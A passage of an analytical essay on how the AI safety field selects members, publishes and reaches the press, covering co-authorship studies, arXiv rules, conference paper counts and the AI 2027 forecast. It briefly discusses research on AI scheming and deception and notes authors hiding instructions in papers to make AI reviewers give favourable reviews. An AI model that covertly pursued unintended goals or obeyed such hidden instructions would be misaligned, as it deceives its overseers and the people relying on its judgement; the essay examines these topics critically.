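To the field's credit, some of its own recruiters worry about what newcomers learn. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people in reading groups may skim the texts and come to believe the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some notice that they are confused and believe the conclusions anyway. If this is common, the hundred specialists include people whose agreement is no evidence that the conclusions are true.

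Once people have joined, their professional and private lives often overlap. Transformer reports that almost any AI safety researcher in the San Francisco area has close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. It cites Paul Christiano as an example of the professional ties. He worked at OpenAI before founding the research centre from which METR grew. When the article appeared, he was head of safety at the American government's AI standards centre and his wife was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. These ties are not improper, and may be unavoidable in a small field, but an outsider who hears the same view from METR, a government official and a foundation may be hearing from people who know each other and have discussed it privately.

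Close ties can also steer a field towards one fashionable line of research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour) "misguided", and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Researchers in language processing complained that newcomers to the subject ignored the mainstream literature and so reinvented existing methods. Such duplication is a concrete harm of the isolation in the third premise, though it concerns methods rather than beliefs about extinction.

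### Scheming machines and signing apes

A close-knit group may also read too much into its own experiments. In the 1970s several teams taught apes to sign and reported that the apes had begun to use language. Critics who studied recordings of one chimpanzee, Nim, found that he was often copying signs his teachers had just made. The teachers cared about the animals, wanted the project to succeed, and were generous in deciding what counted as a sentence.

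In 2025 a team led by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield argued that research on AI scheming risked the same mistakes. Scheming means that a system covertly pursues goals its makers didn't intend. In a passage that Transformer quotes, the team says that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers reporting scheming. It says these authors belong to a tight-knit community that has long argued that AGI may be near, and that their sincere worry may make them prone to "over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours".

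The critique doesn't rule out scheming, and according to Transformer, its authors want more rigorous research precisely because they take the risk seriously. The comparison with Nim is also imperfect, because nobody can rerun his childhood, whereas a sceptic with access to a model can repeat a test hundreds of times and change one instruction to see whether the behaviour disappears.

But repeating a test can only settle disputes about what a system does. Neither Bengio nor LeCun disputed that the attack on Hugging Face had happened, but they disagreed about what it meant. Nim's teachers and their critics likewise interpreted the same signs differently. One safeguard would be to give transcripts of AI tests to both graders who doubt the danger and graders who fear it, and to publish both sets of verdicts.

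### Who writes papers with whom

The second premise implies that AI safety researchers mostly work with one another. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested a version of this by measuring how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 609 of these matched both safety and ethics keywords. They then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of the 6,442 papers.

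They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. Of the collaborations that included a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. They also measured how many steps through shared co-authors separated each safety researcher from each ethics researcher. Five or fewer steps connected 16.9% of these pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random, so the two groups are further apart than chance would explain.

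The headline figure overstates the gap. By the study's own percentages, about half of collaborations would stay within a field even if people ignored fields when choosing co-authors. Roytburg and Miller also labelled authors by the papers they had written. Writing a safety paper together pushes both people towards the safety label, so co-authors tend to match automatically.

The labels also obscure how many authors work on both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one or the other, which can't be right. Someone with only safety papers can't have written one with someone who has only ethics papers, so the rate among such people would be 100% by definition. The calculation must have assigned authors with a mixed record to one side or the other, and by the study's count they made up 51% of those on the map.

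Roytburg and Miller add that the link between the fields is fragile because it runs through a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 86.4% with the field labels shuffled. Nearly all of the concentration comes from a few prolific authors having a great many collaborators, which would be true whatever the fields were.

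The study leaves out preprints and journals, where much work on AGI risk appears. Researchers can also read and criticise people they never write with. Many safety papers aim to make present systems reliable, so their authors may have no view on extinction. Roytburg and Miller give modest support to the second premise. Comparing another pair of neighbouring fields, such as robotics and computer vision, would show whether the gap is unusual.

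### Experts by definition

Roytburg and Miller had to decide which papers counted as safety research, and governments face the same decision when they choose safety experts. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this choice affects what researchers read, whom they work with, and whose advice politicians hear. They find that researchers and organisations often define AI safety in practice by catastrophic risks from future systems, although many people in the field say it means preventing harm from AI. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, says it exists mainly because powerful AI with the wrong goals may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced.

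Under that narrower definition, someone who has spent ten years studying biased hiring software isn't a safety expert. A minister convening a panel on AI safety could leave her out without anyone arguing that her work was bad. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would instead count as AI safety any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They also object to treating the field as a branch of engineering, which would exclude theorists of catastrophe such as Bostrom.

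The way a group is defined can also make its members appear to agree. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists But Its Impact Is Uncertain* says that nobody can define the community precisely, then identifies its members partly by their fear that AI will end humanity or at least worsen existing problems. Finding that members chosen this way are worried is not evidence about AI, because worry was one of the criteria for choosing them.

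A wider definition would give the minister better advice about the whole range of AI's harms, but not necessarily a better estimate of the chance of extinction. The specialist in hiring software may know no more than other people about whether an AI system could overpower an army, but she might still notice that a forecast relies on an unexamined assumption about how companies and governments will use the technology, which she does know about.

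### Eighty-one peer-reviewed papers

If the narrowness argument is right, its effects should show up in journals. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the peer-reviewed literature on AI and existential risk. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly work, in September 2024 and found 233 entries. After removing duplicates and papers that didn't focus on the subject, they had 81 left. At least two of the three reviewers read each one.

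The reviewers describe a literature by computer scientists, engineers and some analytical philosophers, with little from the social sciences. Many papers compare machines with people and treat AI as an independent agent that steadily grows more capable. Almost none discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and political conditions that such growth would need. Many assign probabilities to events that have never happened, which the reviewers think makes guesses look precise. Thorstad is one of the exceptions, arguing that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow any runaway growth in machine intelligence.

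These papers share assumptions more than conclusions. According to the reviewers, one author argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another paper, co-written by Kirk-Giannini, suggests that AI agents built on language models could lower the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. These estimates differ too much to give a false impression of agreement about the size of the risk, but the authors may all be neglecting the same facts about economics and politics. That could be worse for a reader than false agreement, because the range of estimates would look like a thorough debate.

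The review also has a selection problem. Its search terms included "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", and a scholar who considers AI an ordinary technology has little reason to write a paper around those phrases. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critics seem to publish outside the two databases they searched, which fits Swoboda and colleagues' finding that most scepticism appears in newspapers and blogs. Bareis and colleagues also write "many" and "a considerable proportion" instead of giving numbers, though 81 papers would have been easy to count.

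The reviewers are not neutral either. They call AI takeover a "wishful worry" and describe some authors' confidence as almost messianic. They say longtermists value possible future people above the living, though most longtermists would say that future people count equally and that there may be far more of them. They also credit Aleph Alpha, a German company, with the computer victory at the board game Go, but it was DeepMind's AlphaGo that won. Their observation about missing subjects is easy to check against the papers and seems sound, but a review of other people's assumptions is not enough to support their judgement that AI takeover is implausible.

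### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind AGI

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed a history for the shared assumptions. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements expect technology to transform humanity, or put great moral weight on the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in the field. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which sought to improve the human stock by controlling who had children.

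If Gebru and Torres are right, the public debate is narrower than it looks. People who want to build AGI quickly and people who fear it would both have inherited the beliefs that it is possible, that it may be close and that the fate of humanity depends on it. A newspaper that quoted one person from each group would seem balanced but leave out everyone who rejects all three beliefs. Gebru and Torres can also cite Yudkowsky, who founded his institute to build a superintelligence before he decided that one would kill everybody.

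Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative and describes the bundle as a loosely connected group of beliefs. The label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the leading AI companies, and enthusiasts who want them to hurry, so it can't explain their views on the risk. It also fits Hinton, Bengio and Russell poorly, since their concern is easier to explain by their work on AI than by membership of any of the seven movements it names.

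The charge about eugenics has another weakness as an objection to risk assessments. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, but nobody stops calculating correlations for that reason. Defenders of Gebru and Torres can reply that the paper is mainly about values. The origin of a value matters more than the origin of a statistical method, because no experiment can show how much weight to give to people who may live in a million years. A reader could therefore take Gebru and Torres's history seriously when someone appeals to a glorious future to justify AGI or neglect of present harms, but it gives her much less reason to doubt Russell's calculation about the coffee robot.

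### How far self-selection discredits a field

Every specialism selects its members, including oncology, as defenders of AI safety can point out, but selection matters more when it depends on the disputed claim itself. Surveys have found that most specialists in philosophy of religion believe in God and most other philosophers don't, probably in large part because believers are more interested in the subject. Few people would settle the existence of God by polling those specialists. The same problem affects estimates of the chance of extinction much more than it affects tests of present-day models.

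Published sceptics select themselves as well. People who find an argument for catastrophe silly usually don't write a rebuttal, and those who do tend to have an extra motive, such as a political cause, a business or a long-standing quarrel. The papers by Ahmed's team and by Gebru and Torres both appeared in one special issue of *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors' view that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" constrain what computer scientists can publish. Editors with that view are unlikely to have chosen many defences of the industry or its favourite causes. The sceptics' selection doesn't cancel the worriers', so averaging the two groups' views still wouldn't tell a reader what people in neither group think.

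Members of the AI safety community also disagree with each other, often in public. Collier's review of Yudkowsky's book, Hendrycks's attack on interpretability research and Elmore's accusation against Coefficient show that they don't simply repeat a shared doctrine. But much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is, how it would happen and what would prevent it. Neel Nanda's estimate of 10% and Yampolskiy's of 99% are far apart, but someone whose estimate is 0.1% would find both alarming. Internal debate can correct errors that some members notice, but it does less to correct an assumption that everyone made before joining.

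Outsiders are partly to blame for having examined so little of the work. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Critics can't fairly refuse to read a body of work and then hold its lack of outside readers against it. But any errors that survived because academics were too proud to look still make the work less reliable.

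The third premise is becoming less true. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS, a mentoring programme for beginners, rose about twentyfold in three years. People who join the field for a good career can do so without first accepting its gloomiest conclusion, so their opinions may come to vary more than those of the pioneers. But MATS admits almost as small a share of applicants as Harvard does, and its mentors are established researchers.

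## How publication venues filter risk assessments

Outsiders can examine only the work that reaches them. A safety researcher with an essay on the chance of an AI takeover can post it on a forum immediately, send it to a journal and wait a year, or expand it into a book. Her argument may be the same each time, but the venue affects who checks it before publication and who reads it.

### Eight routes to a reader

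| Route | Who can publish | Who checks beforehand | Typical wait | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post | Anyone with an account | Moderators, mostly for newcomers | Minutes to days | Safety researchers and interested amateurs |
| Alignment Forum post | Members, and others by submission | Nobody for members, forum staff for others | None for members, up to three days for others | Alignment researchers |
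| arXiv preprint | Researchers whom an established author endorses | Volunteer moderators | Hours to weeks | Researchers and science reporters |
| Conference paper | Anyone whose paper the reviewers accept | Several unpaid reviewers | Three months or more | Machine learning researchers |
| Journal article | Anyone whose paper the editor accepts | An editor and two or three reviewers | Months to years | Specialists, and officials who want peer-reviewed evidence |
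| Company report | Company staff | Colleagues, lawyers and communications staff | Up to the company | Customers, reporters and regulators |
| Book | Authors with a publisher | An editor | A year or more | The general public |
| Opinion piece | Writers an editor wants, often well-known ones | An editor | Days to weeks | Newspaper readers and politicians |

The waiting times are approximate, but journals often publish more slowly than the subject they cover changes. The 2026 review of 81 papers on AI and existential risk, for example, relied on a literature search from September 2024, nearly two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

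Moderators, reviewers and editors also look for different things. arXiv's moderators check that a submission is a scholarly contribution, but not that its conclusion is true. Peer reviewers judge the argument and methods but rarely repeat the experiments. Opinion editors want timely, readable pieces. None of them can verify an estimate such as a 10% probability of extinction, so publication in a good journal is some evidence of careful reasoning but hardly any evidence that the estimate is right.

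### Who may post on the Alignment Forum

The team behind LessWrong launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 as a more selective site for researchers. The forum had 50 to 100 members, according to its 2021 guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Members can post and comment without review, and can promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify, and the forum is likely to invite someone only after several members are excited about her work. It advises people who want to join to write good posts on LessWrong in the meantime.

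Non-members can also submit posts to the Alignment Forum, which promises them a decision within three days. Anyone can read their posts on LessWrong in the meantime. So people can publish without being members, but the membership rule affects whose work reaches researchers who read the forum and skip LessWrong.

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher describes being refused membership by the forum's moderators after what the post calls a long and opaque process. The forum had published a post the researcher co-wrote summarising 70 papers on interpretable machine learning, but as a non-member, the researcher couldn't reply to comments on it there. In a reply, a member of the forum's team wrote that they almost never invite anyone they don't trust a lot, or anyone without a long record of contributions. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment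 Forum*, a moderator planned to read a candidate's comments and consider whether he would reliably promote them, but found it hard to explain what made a comment helpful. Outsiders have no way to check whether these judgements are good.

The rule does not require members to choose people who agree with them, but it may lead them to do so. A researcher who thinks the danger is imaginary would have to excite several people who have built careers on it, with work those people might consider irrelevant.

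The guide argues that a good forum now serves a young field better than journals do, because posts appear at once, are easy to share, and receive ratings from many readers. It calls these ratings a form of peer review, but they are a weak one, since a vote shows that a reader liked a post but not whether the reader checked it. Forum comments are more useful, and unlike many journals' reviews, they are public.

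### arXiv and the position paper

Most machine learning papers appear first on arXiv, a free preprint site where readers download tens of millions of papers a month, according to Physics Today. Under its *Submission Guidelines*, a paper submitted by 2 p.m. Eastern time can appear at 8 p.m. if the moderators don't object. Papers don't need a reviewer's approval, so arXiv has long given people outside the leading conferences an easy way to reach the same readers.

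It has become harder for people who write about AGI risk to post position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, on arXiv. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider position papers and literature reviews only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors must supply proof of acceptance, The Decoder reports. Moderators could previously admit such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. arXiv explained that AI tools had made papers without new research quick to write and that it was receiving too many of them. It still accepts ordinary research papers without peer review, and 404 Media had to correct an article that suggested otherwise.

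An essay that estimates the risk from AGI will usually count as a position paper, because it reasons from evidence that other people collected. Its author used to be able to post it on arXiv during peer review, but now she has to wait for the review or publish elsewhere. The rule applies equally to alarmed and sceptical authors, but it probably hinders safety researchers less, since they have a forum where their colleagues will read the essay anyway. People at rich universities also have alternatives. Stanford Libraries, for example, invites Stanford authors to put their papers in the university's repository, which gives each paper a permanent identifier, while a self-taught critic would have to use a blog.

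arXiv tightened its rules three more times in 2026, as Gault (2026) recounts. In January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where previously an academic email address had been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written papers. In October it limited everyone to two submissions a month. It had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take AI Impacts' survey, chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council. He said that a small proportion of authors were taking up so much of the volunteers' time that good papers could wait for days or weeks.

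Avasthi (2026), a scientist who writes about publishing, objects that the monthly limit makes the amount of new science depend on how much spare time volunteers have. She points out that even rejected submissions count towards the limit. For AGI risk, the endorsement rule probably matters more, because few people write three assessments a month. Yudkowsky would easily find someone to vouch for him, but an unknown writer without contacts in the field might have trouble doing so.

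ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS did the same in 2025. arXiv now requires position papers to be accepted elsewhere first, so the people who run these tracks also influence which arguments appear on arXiv. In an update on the 2025 track, the NeurIPS organisers said they had turned away some "semi-technical" papers without review because the papers were narrow in scope and raised questions that technical reviewers could answer better. The organisers apologised for giving authors only terse reasons, and after intense internal debate they let a few of the papers through to review.

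Their reasoning makes sense, but it leaves some work on AGI risk without an obvious venue. For example, a paper might argue that a new training method makes takeover more likely and support the argument with a small experiment. Technical reviewers may find the experiment too slight, while position-track reviewers may find the paper too technical. The organisers suggested that such papers might fit a specialised workshop, but arXiv doesn't generally treat workshop review as rigorous enough.

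### Why safety researchers skip journals

Many safety researchers don't submit their work to conferences or journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI to lead an alignment nonprofit, said that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time for writing.

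Krueger, the Montreal professor, gave other explanations in a 2023 post on LessWrong. When he asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and that they were too busy with other things.

Speed is a good reason to post a preprint before submitting a paper, but it doesn't explain never submitting one. Most machine learning researchers post preprints and submit papers. Not knowing how to write a paper is a matter of habit and training, and a co-author could help. The remark about audience is more worrying, because colleagues are unlikely to catch mistakes they share.

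Krueger also thinks that the forums damage the field's reputation. He wrote that LessWrong has a history of endorsing claims without enough support, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". When established academics see these claims, some conclude that LessWrong users are on the peak of "mount stupid", slang for the stage when a beginner knows little but feels very sure. Krueger works on AI safety and made the complaint on LessWrong, so it is hard to dismiss him as a hostile outsider. If he is right, academics may ignore good work because it appears on the same forums as poorly supported claims.

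Researchers might lose less by skipping peer review in computer science than in medicine. Conference reviewing is compulsory and unpaid, and Transformer reports that some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. ICML has condemned the practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that tell AI reviewers to give favorable reviews. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it begins, so authors gain less from having them accepted.

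Some alignment researchers now want a journal of their own. *An Alignment Journal*, the project's announcement, describes peer review in the field as fragmented, with significant gaps, and attributes this to a shortage of rewards for reviewers. A dedicated journal could give outsiders a documented check that a forum post lacks. Its value will depend on who the reviewers are. If they all come from the Alignment Forum, their approval will mean that a paper satisfied people who already share its assumptions, and a minister's adviser who sees that it appeared in a journal might not realize this.

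### What companies let their researchers publish

Researchers at AI companies need their employer's permission before they can choose a venue. According to Transformer, OpenAI and DeepMind were fairly relaxed about this until around 2022 and became stricter as they began selling products. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said that most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look rather than whether it was correct, and that people avoid starting projects they don't expect to be able to publish.

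A former researcher told Transformer that OpenAI applied a "much, much lower bar" to claims about AI's benefits than to claims about its downsides. If so, readers will underestimate the problems even when every published result is accurate. For example, if a company's researchers finished ten alarming studies and ten reassuring ones, and its reviewers cleared four of the alarming ones and nine of the reassuring ones, four of the thirteen published studies (31%) would be alarming, compared with half of those completed.

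This is compatible with the charge that companies advertise the dangers of AI. An executive can warn in general terms that AI might end the world while his staff remove a specific, embarrassing finding about the current product. The general warning makes the company look powerful and responsible, while the finding might bring a lawsuit.

These accounts come from anonymous former staff at one company, who may have had papers blocked and may resent it. The accounts also don't show how many papers OpenAI held back. Companies could answer the charge by announcing which tests they will run on a model and promising to publish the results, whatever they are. Readers could then notice if a result was missing.

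### What ten conferences accepted

Conference proceedings are easier to study than company archives because accepted papers are public. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. An AI model classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or other, based on its title and abstract. It then checked the safety and ethics candidates again and kept those for which safety or ethics was a main concern.

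The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of those accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. But few of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about the dangers that worry people like Hinton and Yudkowsky.

| Main subject of the safety paper | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (how networks work inside) | 761 |
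| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 |
| Agent foundations (theory of goal-directed systems) | 37 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 6 |
| Control (containing a model that may be hostile) | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |

Silva and Oduro count 28 papers (1.3%) on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, and describe these as the field's research on catastrophic risk. This count is too strict because each paper was assigned only one main subject, and because researchers study scalable oversight out of fear of losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Adding scalable oversight, agent foundations and three papers on deliberately built misbehaving models would bring the total to 181, or about 8%. Some researchers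 study interpretability and alignment training for the same reason.

The six papers on strategy and forecasting are the most likely to contain an estimate of when AGI will arrive or what it might do, but they make up fewer than one in ten thousand of the papers. Conference proceedings contain a lot about how to attack a language model but almost nothing about how likely a catastrophe is.

The study has several limits, most of which Silva and Oduro point out. They looked only at titles and abstracts, so they would miss a paper that discussed takeover in its introduction. They deliberately used a narrow definition of safety, based on the risks that AI companies' policies cover, and put general reliability research in a separate class. They left out forums, preprints, journals, company reports and workshops, where a lot of writing on AGI risk appears. They also left out the conferences' special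 tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and since many tests for dangerous capabilities are benchmarks, the figure of eleven is probably low.

Sorting by AI model also introduced errors. A second model, from a different developer, agreed with the first on 85% of sampled papers about whether safety or ethics was a main concern. But most papers were judged to meet this criterion, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the study's two authors then read the 34 disputed papers and agreed with the first model on 29. Nobody looked for papers that both models had misclassified.

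A harder problem for the idea of a filter is that Silva and Oduro counted acceptances, not submissions. If conferences accepted 14 papers on scheming, reviewers were welcoming if researchers submitted only 15, but hostile if they submitted 300. Krueger's conversations suggest that many safety researchers never submit, and the subject is new, so reviewers are probably not the main reason for the low numbers. Conferences could settle this by publishing acceptance rates by topic.

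Silva and Oduro mainly studied how safety research treats racial harm. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Their definition classified most work on biased language models as ethics rather than safety, which they admit accounts for part of this result. So they also checked the vocabulary of papers regardless of class. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described the harm in terms of safety. They conclude that the field distinguishes a catastrophe from a mere bias according to who suffers. A defender of the field could reply that extinction would kill people of every race, and that dividing the work between safety and ethics doesn't imply that one matters less.

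They also found that about 1% of safety papers studied people, 0.8% used evidence from systems in use, and 0.4% audited such a system. This finding bears more directly on risk assessments, because whether governments and companies would stop a dangerous system depends heavily on how people behave, and these papers contain very little about that.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed mainly peer-reviewed papers to find out what risks safety research addresses and what remedies it proposes. They followed citations to catch newer work that the databases had missed. They defined safety much more broadly, covering an AI system's whole life from design to retirement, and found a large body of practical work on the problems of current systems, such as models that fail when someone tampers slightly with their inputs. They argue that equating AI safety with existential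 risk could exclude researchers who do this work and put off people who doubt predictions of extinction.

The two studies differ on what counts as AI safety, but both find that peer-reviewed work deals mostly with existing systems. This is because researchers can run experiments on those systems and reviewers know how to judge experiments. The claim that fear of extinction dominates AI safety therefore calls for caution, since it may be true of the forums and the funding but isn't true of peer-reviewed papers.

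### Ten papers without an outside check

Acceptance by a conference doesn't mean anyone has confirmed a paper's results. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment research needs stricter checks than other AI research because it tries to show that something terrible won't happen. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time would be excellent at most jobs, but the remaining 0.1% could include the failure that alignment research is trying to rule out.

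Navaie checked ten alignment papers against this standard. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Four reported worst-case results, and nine discussed their own limitations seriously, though he set a low bar for that.

Ten papers can't show much, because if a fifth of all alignment papers cited an independent check, a random sample of ten would still include none that did about 11% of the time. Navaie calculates that the true share could be as high as 27.8% and concludes that the practice "cannot be common". But his calculation accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that he picked the papers at random and classified each one correctly, and he was the only person who classified them. He is also proposing a code of conduct that would require independent verification, so he has a reason to find it missing. He acknowledges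 that this is a pilot and is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with a second reader.

His measure may also be too strict. Other teams can seldom replicate a result before it is published, so a new paper usually has no replication to cite. A more informative study would count how many of the papers anyone tried to reproduce within two years, then do the same for ordinary machine learning papers. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether alignment research is unusually lax about replication or whether replication is rare throughout machine learning.

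### Sceptics in the newspapers

Swoboda and colleagues found that people who doubt the risk of extinction also seldom appear in journals and make their case mostly in popular media. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, for example, told the Spanish newspaper *El País* in 2024 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, made similar remarks to reporters. Swoboda and colleagues name a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as one of the few scholarly exceptions.

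Sceptics who argue in interviews reach far more people than they would in a philosophy journal, but they miss the scrutiny that would force them to set out their premises. Swoboda and colleagues try to provide that scrutiny for three common arguments, including the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In their reconstruction, such talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies keep attention on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for problems that don't exist yet. If it does all this, it distracts people from the harm AI is doing now.

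Executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but so did many academics, politicians and people from civil society, which weakens the claim that the statement handed the debate to industry. Even if fear of extinction increased investment in AI, some of that money could go towards fixing present harms. A critic who had submitted these claims to a journal might have heard these objections privately from reviewers and answered them before publication.

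Swoboda and colleagues explain that they aim to reconstruct a plausible version of the argument rather than describe accurately what any particular person believes. Refuting their version therefore doesn't refute Gebru or Mitchell, since either might reject one of its premises.

As with scheming research, nobody has published the number of submissions, so it is unclear whether journals reject sceptical papers or seldom receive any. Either way, an official who finds few detailed replies in a scholarly database could easily make the mistake of assuming that few good ones exist.

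### AI 2027, from a website to the vice president

*AI 2027* shows that an assessment can spread widely without appearing in a journal or at a conference. The AI Futures Project published the scenario on its own website on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was already known on the forums for a 2021 LessWrong post on how AI might develop up to 2026. He later worked at OpenAI, and when he left in 2024 he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. His co-authors included Scott Alexander, whose blog has a large following.

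The team sought criticism before publication. It ran about 25 exercises in which people acted out how governments and companies might respond to advanced AI, and it collected comments from more than 100 people. Bengio recommended the result. The exercises and comments may well have provided more feedback than a journal's two or three reviewers would have, but the team chose whom to ask and which objections to answer.

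The *New York Times* ran a column on the scenario the day it came out, and Kokotajlo and Alexander discussed it on a popular technology podcast. In May, Vice President JD Vance told the *Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause its work on AI, Vance doubted that it could if China kept going. If Kokotajlo had instead submitted a paper to a conference in April, it would probably still have been under review when Vance spoke.

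In June a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model behind the scenario's dates. The model extrapolated the length of coding task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the doubling before. If the first doubling takes T months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

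T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T.

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, AI systems could handle tasks of unlimited length after 45 months, however short the tasks they can manage today. A thousandfold increase in task length takes ten doublings, or about 29 months, and a millionfold increase takes twenty, or about 40 months. So if today's systems could only handle tasks a thousandth as long, the forecast date would move back by less than a year, compared with nearly four years if every doubling took 4.5 months.

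titotal objected that the shape of the curve therefore produced much of the conclusion, and that the authors had offered little evidence for that shape. He also found differences between the model's computer code and its written description. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, conceded several errors and revised the model, but he defended the accelerating curve. An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have no upper limit, he argued, and steady doubling never gets there. This is a fair reason to expect acceleration at some point. It doesn't show that acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

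titotal could find these problems because the authors had published their code and assumptions, which companies seldom do with their internal forecasts. The exchange took place in public within weeks, and it was more detailed than most peer review. But it took place mainly on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong, where the readers were people who already followed such arguments. Vance had read the scenario a month before the critique appeared, and few of the people who learned about *AI 2027* from a newspaper are likely to have heard that its authors later corrected the model.

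## Whom the press quotes and whom the public trusts

Few people read the journals and forums where specialists argue about AGI risk. Most get a sentence or two of expert opinion in a news article, so their impression of what experts believe depends partly on whom the reporter quoted.

### How reporters choose an expert

Reporters on deadline need sources who respond quickly and say something usable. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, interviewed British technology journalists for *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019). One said that when reporters, especially broadcasters, find somebody with "a plausible manner", they may stick with that person for too long. A new source takes time to find and may turn out to be dull. This habit favours people who have been on air before over specialists who reply slowly and with many qualifications.

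Some journalists at tabloids and online outlets said they had to meet traffic targets, which push them towards subjects that readers already click on. This favours famous people such as Hinton, whose departure from Google made headlines when a lecturer with the same views would not have.

Companies also make their experts easy to quote. One journalist estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some of the journalists interviewed regularly wrote articles from press releases, though others strongly denied doing so. Some also admitted to reusing quotes from other outlets. By Goldman's reasoning, a reader who sees the same quote in twenty articles has still heard from only one person, though it may feel like more.

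Reporters who want a strong quote will tend to skip the middle of the range, because blunt positions such as "AI could kill us all" and "that's nonsense" fit in a headline. A hedged answer such as "perhaps 5%, depending on what you count" doesn't, although it is close to the median answer in AI Impacts' surveys.

Many reporters then look for someone to contradict the first speaker. This protects readers from hearing only one side, but it gives each side equal space however many experts hold each view. If 90 of 100 researchers agreed about something, an article with one quote from each side would make them look evenly split. Nobody knows the true split on AGI risk, so it is hard to say which side gains. The practice also limits the debate to people who accept the reporter's question. An article about whether AGI will wipe out humanity has an obvious place for Bengio and LeCun, but not for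 Gebru, who thinks the question draws attention away from what companies are doing now.

### Ten scholars with most of the mentions

In 2018 the Reuters Institute found that industry supplied 33% of the sources in British coverage of AI and universities 17%. The following year it studied which academics the press was using. It took the 150 most cited AI specialists with academic email addresses in each of Britain and the United States, then counted how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets had mentioned each one in connection with AI between September 1980 and September 2019.

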